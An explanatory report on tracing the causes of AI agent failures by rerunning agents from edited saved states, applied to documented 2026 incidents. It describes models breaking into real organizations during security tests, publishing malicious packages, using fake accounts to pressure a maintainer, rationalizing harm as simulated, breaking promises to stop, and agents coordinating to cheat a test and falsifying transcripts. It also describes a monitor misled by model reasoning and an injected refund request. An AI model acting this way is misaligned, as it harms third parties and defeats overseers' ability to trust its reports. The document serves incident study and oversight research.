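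The relabelled versions contain the claim twice, so the repetition might have drawn the model's attention to it. To test this, Chen and colleagues repeated the claim inside the model's own reasoning, which raised the rate by only 6.7 points. They tested mostly older models, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, corrected the claim every time under every label.

The labels hardly changed the final answers. Models often worked out the right result without mentioning the wrong one, so the label mainly affected whether they wrote about the error. Someone reading two transcripts could conclude that one model had caught the mistake and the other had missed it, even though both reached the same answer. An investigator who swaps the source of the forged email should therefore count how often the agent pays, rather than how often it comments on the email.

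### Identical snapshots that ran differently

These comparisons depend on the restored state being a true copy of the original, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp show how an error can escape notice. In their test environment, tools fail at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. The software decides which calls fail by reading from a sequence of numbers, and a starting value called a seed determines the entire sequence. They saved 24 states, restored each in a process with the same seed, and had a simple fixed program finish the task. Using hashes, they confirmed that every restored copy was identical to its snapshot.

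Even so, the restored run differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states at the lower failure rate and in 20 at the higher one. The original run had used part of the random sequence before the snapshot, but the restored copies started the sequence from the beginning, so different tool calls failed. Once the snapshot also recorded the position in the sequence, all 24 states matched at both rates.

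Two obvious checks would have missed the fault. Five copies restored from the same snapshot agreed with one another in all 24 states, and the final grades matched because the program retried failed calls until they worked. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want researchers to publish a replay certificate, the measured rate at which an unedited restored run agrees with a separate reference run, such as the original. Their test did not use a language model, so it does not show how often a fault like this would change a model's decision.

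A restored run may be unable to match the original exactly if the model runs on a provider's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeatedly sent one such model the same text with the same seed, and the outputs differed in all four comparisons. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched. For hosted models, they ask for a statistical certificate showing that restored and original runs produce similar outcomes at similar rates. ActiveGraph's replay cannot supply one because it reuses stored answers instead of querying the model again.

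### Causal Agent Replay and DoVer

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents software that reruns an agent from a chosen step and measures how often the bad outcome recurs. The investigator can force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, switch to another model, or have the same model choose its action again. In Shah's example, a customer tells a support agent to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent finds the order, decides to grant the refund, pays it and sends the customer a polite reply. The call that issues the refund only carries out the earlier decision.

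To find that decision, the software goes back to each step in turn and has the model choose again from the same context. Every later step then runs again too. Suppose the model decides on the refund in 30% of attempts. Rerunning from the harmless order lookup lowers the refund rate from 100% in the observed run to 30%, because the model also has to make the refund decision again. Rerunning from the decision also gives 30%, while rerunning from the later call leaves the rate at 100%. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which choosing again still makes a statistically clear difference.

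This rule finds the last point at which the run could still have succeeded by chance. It would be less useful for the invoice agent if that agent paid the forger almost every time it read the email, because rerunning the decision would usually give the same result. The investigator would then learn more by replacing the mailbox search result.

Some failures need two mistakes. In one of Shah's simulations, the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong, and the published totals imply that each does so 30% of the time when rerun. With one mistake held in place, rerunning the other step lowers the failure rate from 100% to 30%. Each step then seems to account for 70 points, or 140 together, although rerunning both lowers the rate by only 91 points, from 100% to 9%. Shah divides the credit using the Shapley value, which averages a step's effect over the cases where the other step is held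 and where it is rerun:

½ [(0.30 − 0.09) + (1.00 − 0.30)] = 0.455.

The two shares add up to the total of 0.91, unlike the responsibility scores for database rows. The software estimated them at 0.44 and 0.45. Shah validated the software only on simulations with known causes, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that the paper gives no figure for how faithfully the software replays real runs.

DoVer tries to repair a failed run by dividing it into separate attempts and having a model guess the faulty step in each. It then edits an instruction or a plan at that step and continues the run from a checkpoint. Ma and colleagues report that this turned 18% of failures into successes on one set of tasks, 28% on another, and 49% on mathematics problems with a different agent system. The reruns confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of the guesses and left the rest undecided.

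A successful repair is weak evidence about the original cause. If someone told the invoice agent to pay only accounts in the supplier database, the money would go to the right place, but the fix wouldn't show where the wrong number came from. Ma and colleagues found that several edits could each repair the same failure, so they judge DoVer by whether it repairs failures, not by whether it assigns blame correctly.

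A rerun can also succeed by chance, which makes a useless correction look effective. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if any one of several proposed corrections leads to success. If an unedited rerun would succeed 20% of the time, at least one of three useless corrections would appear to work in 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of cases. An investigator who uses either method should therefore rerun the agent without an edit as well.

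### The invoice case in 400 runs

Suppose the company saved the invoice agent's state just after the mailbox search returned the forged email. A later starting point would be worse, because the model might already have copied the new account number into its reasoning. The investigator restores the state with a payment tool that records orders without sending money, then runs 100 continuations under each of four conditions. The results, which are invented, are:

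| Context | Paid the new account | Paid the old account | Made no payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 92 | 5 | 3 |
| Without the email | 3 | 95 | 2 |
| Without the policy | 91 | 6 | 3 |
| Without the manager's request | 0 | 0 | 100 |

For payments to the new account, the differences from the intact context are:

| Input removed | Fall in the rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 89 points | 80 to 93 |
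| Policy | 1 point | −7 to 9 |
| Manager's request | 92 points | 84 to 96 |

The simplest textbook formula for such intervals works badly here because it treats a result of 0 in 100 as if it had no uncertainty. Newcombe's method avoids this. It first finds a plausible range for each rate, from l to u, using Wilson's formula, then combines the ranges. If d is the difference between the rates p₁ and p₂, the interval runs from

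d − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²) to d + √((u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²).

The rate is 0.92 with the email (range 0.850 to 0.959) and 0.03 without it (range 0.010 to 0.085), a difference of 0.89. The lower limit of the difference is 0.89 − √(0.070² + 0.055²) = 0.80, and the upper limit is 0.89 + √(0.039² + 0.020²) = 0.93.

In its log, the agent recorded the request as the cause and the policy as the reason. The request was necessary. The policy had no detectable effect on this payment, although 100 runs per condition are too few to rule out an effect of several points. The email, which the agent left out of its log, redirected almost all of the money.

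The request and the email have similar effects on payments to the new account, but the other columns show that the request prompts the agent to pay and the email determines which account it pays. Without the request, the agent pays nobody. Without the email, it still pays the invoice 98 times out of 100, nearly always into the old account. Shapley values would divide the 92 points in a way that is arithmetically fair but hides this difference. If removing both inputs also left no payments to the new account, the request would get 47.5 points and the email 44.5.

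In three reruns without the email, the agent still paid the new account, whose number it could not have guessed. The investigator reads those transcripts and finds that the agent searched the mailbox again. The edit had removed the email from the context but not from the mailbox. To measure the email's full effect, the investigator has to delete it from both.

These rates describe what the agent tends to do, but the company lost one particular payment. If removing the email never causes a payment to the new account, about (92 − 3) / 92 = 97% of the payments to that account would not have gone there without the email in the context. This is strong evidence that the original payment also depended on the email, though the investigator cannot rerun the original event.

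### Two documents with the same account number

Now suppose the forger had also sent a letter with the same new account, and the company had filed it with the invoice. The agent's context at the saved point contains both the letter and the email. With 100 invented runs per condition, the results might be:

| Context | Paid the new account | Fall from the first row | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
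| Both documents present | 95 | | |
| Without the email | 93 | 2 points | −5 to 9 |
| Without the letter | 92 | 3 points | −4 to 11 |
| Without either | 3 | 92 points | 84 to 95 |

Like the clerk's two invoices, each document would seem harmless if tested separately, because the effect appears only when both are removed. The runs do not show which one the agent relied on in the original payment, but this hardly matters for prevention, because the company has to deal with both.

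The investigator can easily find the duplicate by searching the context for the account number. Influences that don't share a distinctive string are harder to match. If the email said that the usual phone call could wait and the manager had written that speed mattered more than procedure, either sentence might be enough to make the agent skip the call. The investigator would have to notice that both sentences could lead the agent to skip the call, or test combinations without knowing which ones matter. Ten inputs form 45 pairs, which would take 4,500 runs at 100 runs per pair. Removing several suspicious inputs at once, then restoring them one by one if the behaviour disappears, would usually take fewer runs.

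### Cost and retired models

An investigator can detect a large effect with few runs. If the agent paid the forger in 9 of 10 runs with the email and in none of 10 without it, the interval for the email's effect would run from 49 to 98 percentage points. Small effects require many more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point fall from 92%, an investigator would need about 590 runs per condition. The company can reasonably establish the email's role first and leave the policy's exact effect uncertain.

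Rerunning the agent becomes harder once the provider retires its model. A developer that has kept an old model can still run it, and Anthropic resampled transcripts when it investigated its own 2026 incidents, but an outside company needs the provider's help. Running a newer model instead tests whether the email would mislead that newer model. If the newer model also pays the forger with the context intact, the result is a useful warning about the email but only indirect evidence about the retired model. If it refuses, the result does little to explain why the retired model paid.

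Even while a model is still available, the investigator may not be able to confirm that the provider is running the same version. The hosted responses that Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined included no identifier for the configuration that produced them.

### Side effects and unnatural contexts

Other tools besides the payment tool need harmless substitutes. Shah's software leaves tools with real side effects out of scope and uses simulated ones. A recording of the original tool results is not enough, because an edited run can make calls that the original never made. Without the forged email, the invoice agent might look up the supplier's address or search an archive, and the substitute would have to return a sensible result. Restoring a database can also fail silently. In one environment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into place, but the software kept using the versions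 in its memory.

An agent's environment can affect it as much as its conversation history does. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a test called ChainSWE, in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same program. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when researchers reset the program to a correct state before each one, but only 36.5% when the agents had to build on their own earlier work. Someone who edited only the conversation before running such an agent again would leave the faulty code in place and could wrongly conclude that past mistakes did not matter.

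Editing only the agent's history can also create a situation that would never occur in use. Suppose the invoice agent has already saved the forger's account in the supplier database. If an investigator removes the email but leaves the database unchanged, the agent will find an account change that nothing in its history explains. It may stop to ask a question because of this mismatch, instead of making the payment. The investigator would then attribute the missing payment to the email's absence, although the mismatch created by the edit was partly responsible.

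The condition without the manager's request has the same weakness. An agent with no task will not pay anyone, so those 100 runs are weaker evidence than they appear. A better comparison would replace the request with another ordinary one, such as asking for a list of unpaid invoices. For the email, the investigator could substitute a routine message from the same supplier and then, in a separate set of runs, change only the account number in the original. If both edits stop the payments to the forger, the gap left by deleting the email cannot be what stopped them.

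## Anthropic's 2026 incidents: a stated belief taken for a cause, then tested

The 400 runs in the invoice case are invented, but Anthropic ran similar experiments in 2026, after its models had broken into real organizations' systems during security tests. The company had first attributed the attacks to what the models believed. It withdrew that explanation six weeks later because its evidence for the belief was what the models had written.

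### The explanation of 30 July

The models were working on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. The prompt told each model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misconfiguration, the internet was in fact open, and three models used it:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most people install Python software. Fifteen outside systems ran the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
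- An internal research model lost its assigned target when the test environment shut that machine down. It went looking for the target and broke into another company's system.
- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target and downloaded the company's user data. It did this in four separate runs.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explained that Claude "believed everything it initially encountered was part of the simulation" and treated real systems as part of the exercise. The report therefore judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend.

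The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If a false belief caused the attacks, Anthropic mainly had to seal its test environments and write truthful prompts. But if the models would have attacked despite serious doubts, those changes would leave the fault in place wherever else people used the models.

The July post included evidence that fit its explanation poorly. It reported that Opus 4.7 had continued after recognizing a real system, and that Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". Mythos 5 then talked itself out of this concern, partly because the computers' date was in 2026, which it took as a sign of staging. Anthropic criticized how far the model had gone, but still accepted that it held the belief it stated and that this belief led to the attack.

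The order of events gave some reason to doubt that the stated belief led to the plan. Mythos 5 settled on the malicious package between its 60th and 69th actions, and did not argue that the internet was probably simulated until action 82. It may have assumed a simulation all along, as the prompt had told it to, but it wrote this argument when it already had a plan to defend.

### The withdrawal

On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggested that the models might have interpreted evidence so that they could keep believing they were in a simulation. It left open whether they had knowingly disregarded signs that the systems were real. On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew the original account. The company wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims "based solely on what Claude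 said it believed", and that its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

The new account describes two faults. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that help justify what the model is doing. Recklessness means continuing a task even when this could cause harm. Besides reading the transcripts, Anthropic tested for these faults by inserting questions at various points, examining activations and resampling the models from edited transcripts.

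The first explanation still appears in some places, although it was withdrawn. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, which covers the September post, says that the environment misled the model by accident "and the model believed it".

### The same evidence with and without its context

The researchers tested whether Mythos 5 could recognize a real system at all. They showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. In the original chain of thought, the model had clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet only three times, about 1% of its actions. It described the result as part of the simulation for 72% of its actions and ignored the question of whether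 the system was real for 27%.

The model could therefore recognize the evidence, but something in its context led it to a different reading. Bias may be the cause, but the copies also had to answer a direct question and had not read a prompt that ruled out internet access. A model that trusts its prompt should give realistic details somewhat less weight, especially since designers of such exercises add them on purpose.

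But the discount has limits. Suppose the prompt makes a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each tool result is twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. If the results are independent, then after seven of them the odds in favour of the real internet are

2⁷ / 99 = 128 / 99,

or slightly better than even. Mythos 5 saw hundreds of realistic results. They were not independent, because a complete replica of the internet would produce all of them, but a complete replica is itself hard to believe in. Mythos 5 never tested the idea systematically.

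Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. The rate was about 15% by action 250 and near zero when the model published the package around action 1,400, although it had seen much more evidence by then. Software twice replaced the long context with a shorter version during the run, and the rate rose to about 40% after the second replacement. The stated belief thus depended partly on how much of the model's own history was in its context.

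The wording of the question also affected the answers. When the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with people, though it calls the effect small. The promise of privacy may instead have prompted the model to admit to concerns whether or not it had them. Karvonen and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's account of what had influenced it changed completely with the question, so the answers given under a promise of privacy are not necessarily more truthful.

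When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and wrote that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or reduced its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 2% or less.

### Changing the evidence and rerunning the model

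None of these questions shows what would have stopped the attack. For that, Anthropic went back to action 67, where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the malicious package, and edited the preceding output. Some versions contained signs of the real internet, such as genuine certificate details, and others contained signs of a simulation. The model then continued for five turns:

| Evidence added at action 67 | Model wrote that the target may be real | Model acted outside its sandbox |
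|---|---|---|
| None | About 11% | About 45% |
| Signs of the real internet | 88% | About 45% |
| Signs of a simulation | Almost never | About 45% |

The evidence changed what the model wrote but had no clear effect on what it did. If both columns count the same runs, at least 33% (88 + 45 − 100) of the runs with signs of the real internet contained both the doubt and the action. In one of them, the model noted that it might be looking at the real package index and wrote "proceeding regardless". Starting from action 58, when Mythos 5 was still only exploring, between 74% and 89% of runs included actions outside the sandbox, whatever the researchers added.

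A different edit did work. In one line at the start of a tool result, the researchers told the model that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. After reading this, the model never continued with the original upload, though in 22% of the runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

### Neither a plain lie nor a sufficient cause

If the stated belief had been a lie, Mythos 5 would have known that it was attacking real systems and written the opposite. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Its response to the unambiguous line is also evidence against a lie, because a model that did not care whether its targets were real would have had no reason to stop when it read that line, or to look for a simulated substitute.

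Anthropic argues that Mythos 5 contradicted itself under questioning, so at least one of its answers cannot have been an honest report of its beliefs. But the model may have had no settled belief to report. It may have given whichever answer was most plausible in context each time, in which case neither "honest" nor "dishonest" describes the answers well. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

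The belief was also not sufficient to produce the attack. With signs of a simulation added at action 67, the model almost never expressed doubt, yet it acted outside the sandbox in fewer than half of the runs. A separate experiment points the same way. The researchers inserted a message telling the model to interact only with systems named in its task. It included nothing about whether other systems were real, so a model that believed in the simulation could have gone on believing in it. Mythos 5 nevertheless stopped in most runs when it had just read the message:

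| Model turns between the message and the action | Runs in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No message | 0% |

Anthropic attributes the decline to momentum, meaning that a few turns of the model's own activity can override an instruction. The result would look much the same if any intervening text weakened the message. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers could put harmless text of equal length between the message and the action, like the placebo that Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend.

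Together, the experiments suggest that Mythos 5 used the idea that its target was simulated as a justification for continuing. When the evidence against a simulation was moderate, the model could still write that the target was probably simulated and go on. Only a flat statement that the target was not simulated removed this justification. Asking Mythos 5 what it believed would have been somewhat useful, but would have revealed little about how it would act when it was unsure.

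### The research model that stopped once

In July, Anthropic found the internal research model's behavior somewhat reassuring. The model, the newest of the three, had stopped its attack on its own when it recognized a real company. Anthropic warned against drawing conclusions from so few cases, but wrote that the pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding better.

Resampling shows how little one run can establish. The researchers restarted the model from the point of recognition and let it take up to ten actions, with various changes:

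| Change | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| A fictional name in place of the real company's, or similar edits | 0% |
| Reasoning starts with a statement that the environment is simulated | 0% |
| Reasoning starts with neutral text | 14% |
| Reasoning starts with a statement that the environment is real | 100% |

The real name contributed to the original decision, because the model never stopped without it, but the name alone was usually not enough. As a control, starting the model's reasoning with neutral text raised the rate somewhat, but the increase to 100% is far too large to come from writing the start of the reasoning alone.

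It is unclear how long the model would have continued in the other runs. If every stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping the model, it would have a 52% chance of stopping within 13 stretches (1 − 0.945¹³). Anthropic points out that the decisions may not be independent, and a model that has explained away the evidence once may do so every time.

A stated belief therefore had a very large effect on this model's actions when researchers wrote it into the reasoning. The bias arose earlier, in how the model got from the evidence to the statement. After losing its target, the model spent roughly 50,000 tokens (short pieces of text) testing whether the internet was real. A separate copy judged that 66% of the evidence from this period indicated the real internet, while the original model judged that 31% did. When the researchers replayed the period, the model concluded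 75% of the time that it was in a simulation. Comparing the copy with the original is fairer here than it was for Mythos 5, because this time the original was also trying to work out whether the internet was real.

The model's promises did not reliably predict its behaviour. When asked whether it would continue if it knew the target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 responses. In 210 of those 225, it still continued the task, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it did. Because it had promised to stop only if it knew the target was real, it could attack without breaking the wording of its promise.

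These tests support part of the July explanation. When the researchers changed the instructions so that the model could end an impossible task without penalty, it ended the task every time, within four turns of finding that its target had gone. The lack of an exit, a fault in the exercise, therefore contributed to the attack. Blocking internet access alone would have hidden the model's tendency to look for another target.

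### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Opus 4.7 differed by writing plainly that its target was a real website with real users. When asked directly, it identified the target as a real company in 89% of its answers, and in 75% it also wrote that it had permission to access the system. It reasoned that the site must belong to the exercise because it was reachable from the exercise network and shared the fictional company's name.

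Here the researchers could test the two possible beliefs separately. They resampled the model after adding either evidence that the company was real or evidence that access was forbidden:

| Addition to the transcript | Read data only | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Any action against the real site |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| Registration record of a business several years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
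| Notice on the site forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| Message from the user forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with 48 runs per condition. If that number is right, the notice on the site reduced action by 46 points, with a 95% interval of 26 to 61 by the method used for the invoice case. The registration record reduced it by 2 points, with an interval of −16 to 20. Permission clearly mattered, but the evidence that realism did not matter is weaker than the nearly equal rates suggest. Still, it makes sense that a model that already accepted the site as real would not respond to more proof.

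An investigator who only read the records could easily have missed the role of permission. In resampled runs, the model questioned who owned the site or whether it had authorization only 1.5% of the time. When the researchers asked who had granted permission, it immediately dropped its claim to have it and conceded in every sample that its actions were not permitted. The July account, that Claude believed its targets were part of the exercise, holds up better for Opus 4.7 than for Mythos 5, but the model did not check this belief.

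In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model never described its environment as simulated, so a belief in a simulation cannot explain what it did, although in 87% of its reasoning passages it treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise. It had made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but another misconfiguration prevented it from doing so, and it tried seven more times during the run. Anthropic has not yet examined this case as closely as the others.

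### Weak evidence from activations

The researchers also looked for doubts that Mythos 5 had not written down. They used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, and a simpler tool that measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word.

In sentences that called the environment simulated, the simpler tool found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. The autoencoder gave a larger but less certain result. Of 234 actions for which the reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated, 44 had descriptions indicating that it was real. In one case, Mythos 5 wrote about a simulated payment page while the description mentioned a real one.

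Anthropic calls this evidence inconclusive on its own. The tools are known to invent details. The model had also just read a real payment page, so a description of one may reflect the page's text without showing that the model had drawn a conclusion about its situation. Running the same tool on an environment that really was simulated would help show how often it gives false alarms.

The autoencoder's descriptions also showed signs of rationalization in 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had called its actions harmless. Some contained phrases such as "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing a justification, so the phrase could just summarize the text. For the internal research model, the researchers found such signs in 10 of the 210 responses where it said it would stop and then continued, and no reliable sign in responses where it chose to stop. If the second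 group was only the remaining 15 responses, this difference could be chance, because a rate of 10 in 210 would produce no signs in 15 responses about half the time.

### A monitor misled by the same reasoning

Anthropic has a monitor that reviews transcripts after a run for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour. Its first stage is Claude Opus 4.8 with written instructions. When researchers gave the monitor the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged about 1% of the actions. When they removed the chain of thought but kept the user's messages, tool calls and results, it flagged about 50%.

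Only the reasoning text had changed, so this is good evidence that the text caused the monitor to miss the attack. Mythos 5 had written that its environment was simulated, and the monitor treated the activity as permitted. Anthropic's staff had made much the same mistake in July when they read the same transcript.

Hiding the reasoning from every monitor would not solve the problem. In the internal research model's run, the monitor flagged none of the tool calls or results. It flagged the attack only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it in its reasoning. A company could instead run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and have a person review any transcript where the two versions disagree strongly.

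### Where the biased reasoning came from

Anthropic could not find a single origin for the bias. One plausible source is training, where models often work on imitation websites. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified a reckless or dishonest act, such as guessing passwords, by writing, correctly, that the site was simulated. A model with this experience may assume a simulation whenever it is unsure. However, the behaviour became less common during training, which suggests that training did not consistently reward it.

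A training experiment gives stronger evidence about what reduces the bias. The researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 saved partway through training and trained one version of it with additional exercises, some of which rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. In test scenarios scored from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, this version averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. Anthropic had left early versions of such exercises out of the released model's training because it doubted their quality, and it now considers that a mistake.

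Biased reasoning still does not explain how severe Mythos 5's actions were. Older models such as Opus 4.6 scored worse than Mythos 5 on the same scale. Yet in a simulated version of the capture-the-flag incident, Opus 4.6 did something severely harmful in 21% of runs and Mythos 5 in 82%. The scenarios differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that recklessness or greater ability explains much of the difference.

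### How far to trust the reruns

In the longer reruns, a Claude model invented the results of the tool calls, so the environment was partly simulated. A model that noticed a false detail would have had good reason to call the environment a simulation. Anthropic acknowledges that its edits and invented results cannot perfectly reproduce the original conditions. It also did not restart the runs from the beginning, so the edited transcripts still contained earlier harmful actions that the model may have continued to imitate. The full simulations avoid that problem, but they give a model even more reason to call its environment a simulation. Every model that acted harmfully in them had correctly written that something about the situation was fake.

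Language models also did most of the grading, and people could not check every result. The rates depend heavily on what a grader counts. In the experiment with added evidence, Mythos 5 acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of reruns from action 67. In a comparison of several models, it went ahead in about 77% of reruns from the same action after a single turn. The graders presumably counted different things, and quoting either number as the model's rate of harmful action would mislead readers. Anthropic has more confidence in differences between conditions, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient affects both conditions.

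Despite the July mistake, the researchers write that they trust the chain of thought and answers to follow-up questions most, because they have the most experience interpreting them. They find resampling and activation results more sensitive to details of the method. Their preference is reasonable for some questions. For example, the original text is the best evidence that Mythos 5 considered the possibility of a real attack at action 82, and no rerun could show that. But when the question is what made Mythos 5 continue, its stated reasons are the claim being tested, so the researchers' experience interpreting such reasons doesn't justify preferring them to an experiment.

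Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could build on its analysis. It also signed an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which appeared in October, relied only on an August risk report and so does not check these experiments.

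### A separate investigation by the UK government

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had its own incident with Mythos 5 during a capture-the-flag test in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI found that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs across several models. Those 10 runs included 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

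AISI was more careful from the start about what the model believed. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes AISI researchers on 4 August, five days after Anthropic's first explanation, as unsure "to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test scenario".

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later ran the model in simulated copies of the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. This supports the main result of Anthropic's reruns, that the model could attack without firmly believing it was in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from other companies,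 though Mythos 5 was the most prominent case. They advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation.

The two organizations agree on this point, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. A model's statement that it does not suspect a test could not settle the question, for the same reason that Mythos 5's statements about a simulation could not explain its attack.

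Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers a different set of cases, which the company considers much less severe. It sorts them by what Claude did: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a token or fee that protected data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. None of these categories depends on what Claude believed, so a false account of its reasons would not change a case's category. Anthropic withheld the names of the organizations and some details of each case, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders have little evidence for testing why Claude acted as it did.

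## The OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation: records written by the agents under investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, during a security test. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, then spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, and that stealing answers was a lesser aim. This conclusion depends heavily on reasons the agents wrote down themselves, and some of the agents had falsified parts of their transcripts.

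### A grader that did not exist

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a flag. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of these tasks are unintentionally impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes, and many of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

On 8 July, some of the agents discovered they could leave notes for one another in an internal store of software packages. About 1,200 agents had used this message board by 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

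The agents took only four hours to find a way to produce the correct flag for any task, according to a summary by Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026). But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed a grader, which they called "causal", would read their transcripts to check that they had obtained the flag through the intended flaw. METR understood that no such check was in place, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms this, so an agent could have received full marks just by submitting the flag.

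The imagined grader would have used the same record as an investigator to determine what led to the result. Anything the agents did to deceive the grader could therefore deceive METR too, even though the agents were reasoning about falsifying transcripts to deceive software, not people.

### What METR could examine

METR received a copy of the message board, which contained over 70,000 messages and files. It also received about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR warned that these might omit important events, and OpenAI's check suggested that they covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the last visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the board and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had.

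To test whether this larger set was complete, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for their authors. It traced 93 to the exact actions that produced them and found a probable source for six more. METR learned only during this last visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying transcripts, so an investigation limited to the original two days would have missed this.

| Evidence | Declared or observed | Main reason for doubt |
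|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | Declared | The stated reason may not be what led to the action |
| Messages | The contents are declared; the stored copy shows that something posted them | Agents could use each other's names or might have edited the board |
| Tool calls and results | Normally observed | Some of the results were false |
| Hugging Face's logs | Observed by another company | They show actions but not reasons |
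| Time of each action | Mostly inferred by METR | Estimates can be hours off where few known times are available |

The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each run. METR estimated the times in between from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When it tested the method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. The estimates are good enough to show that the agents could produce correct flags by the early hours of 9 July, two days before they first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers.

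### How METR inferred the motive

METR had AI models read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment, on the morning of 11 July. The models labelled every motive each agent had expressed:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
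| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the agents expressed both of the top two motives (97 + 89 − 100), so METR's conclusion depends on a model's choice of one primary motive for each agent. The model chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or other attempts for about 30. If 15 of the agents in the first group belonged in the second, the two groups would be about equal. METR did not have time to check the labels carefully and says the two motives were often hard to separate.

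The agent that first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers wrote that it "Could retrieve prior agents' hidden logs for exact task", and that even failed attempts might contain something new. Those logs could have contained a solution, a clue about the scorer, or neither. METR describes many agents as having only a broad hope of finding something interesting.

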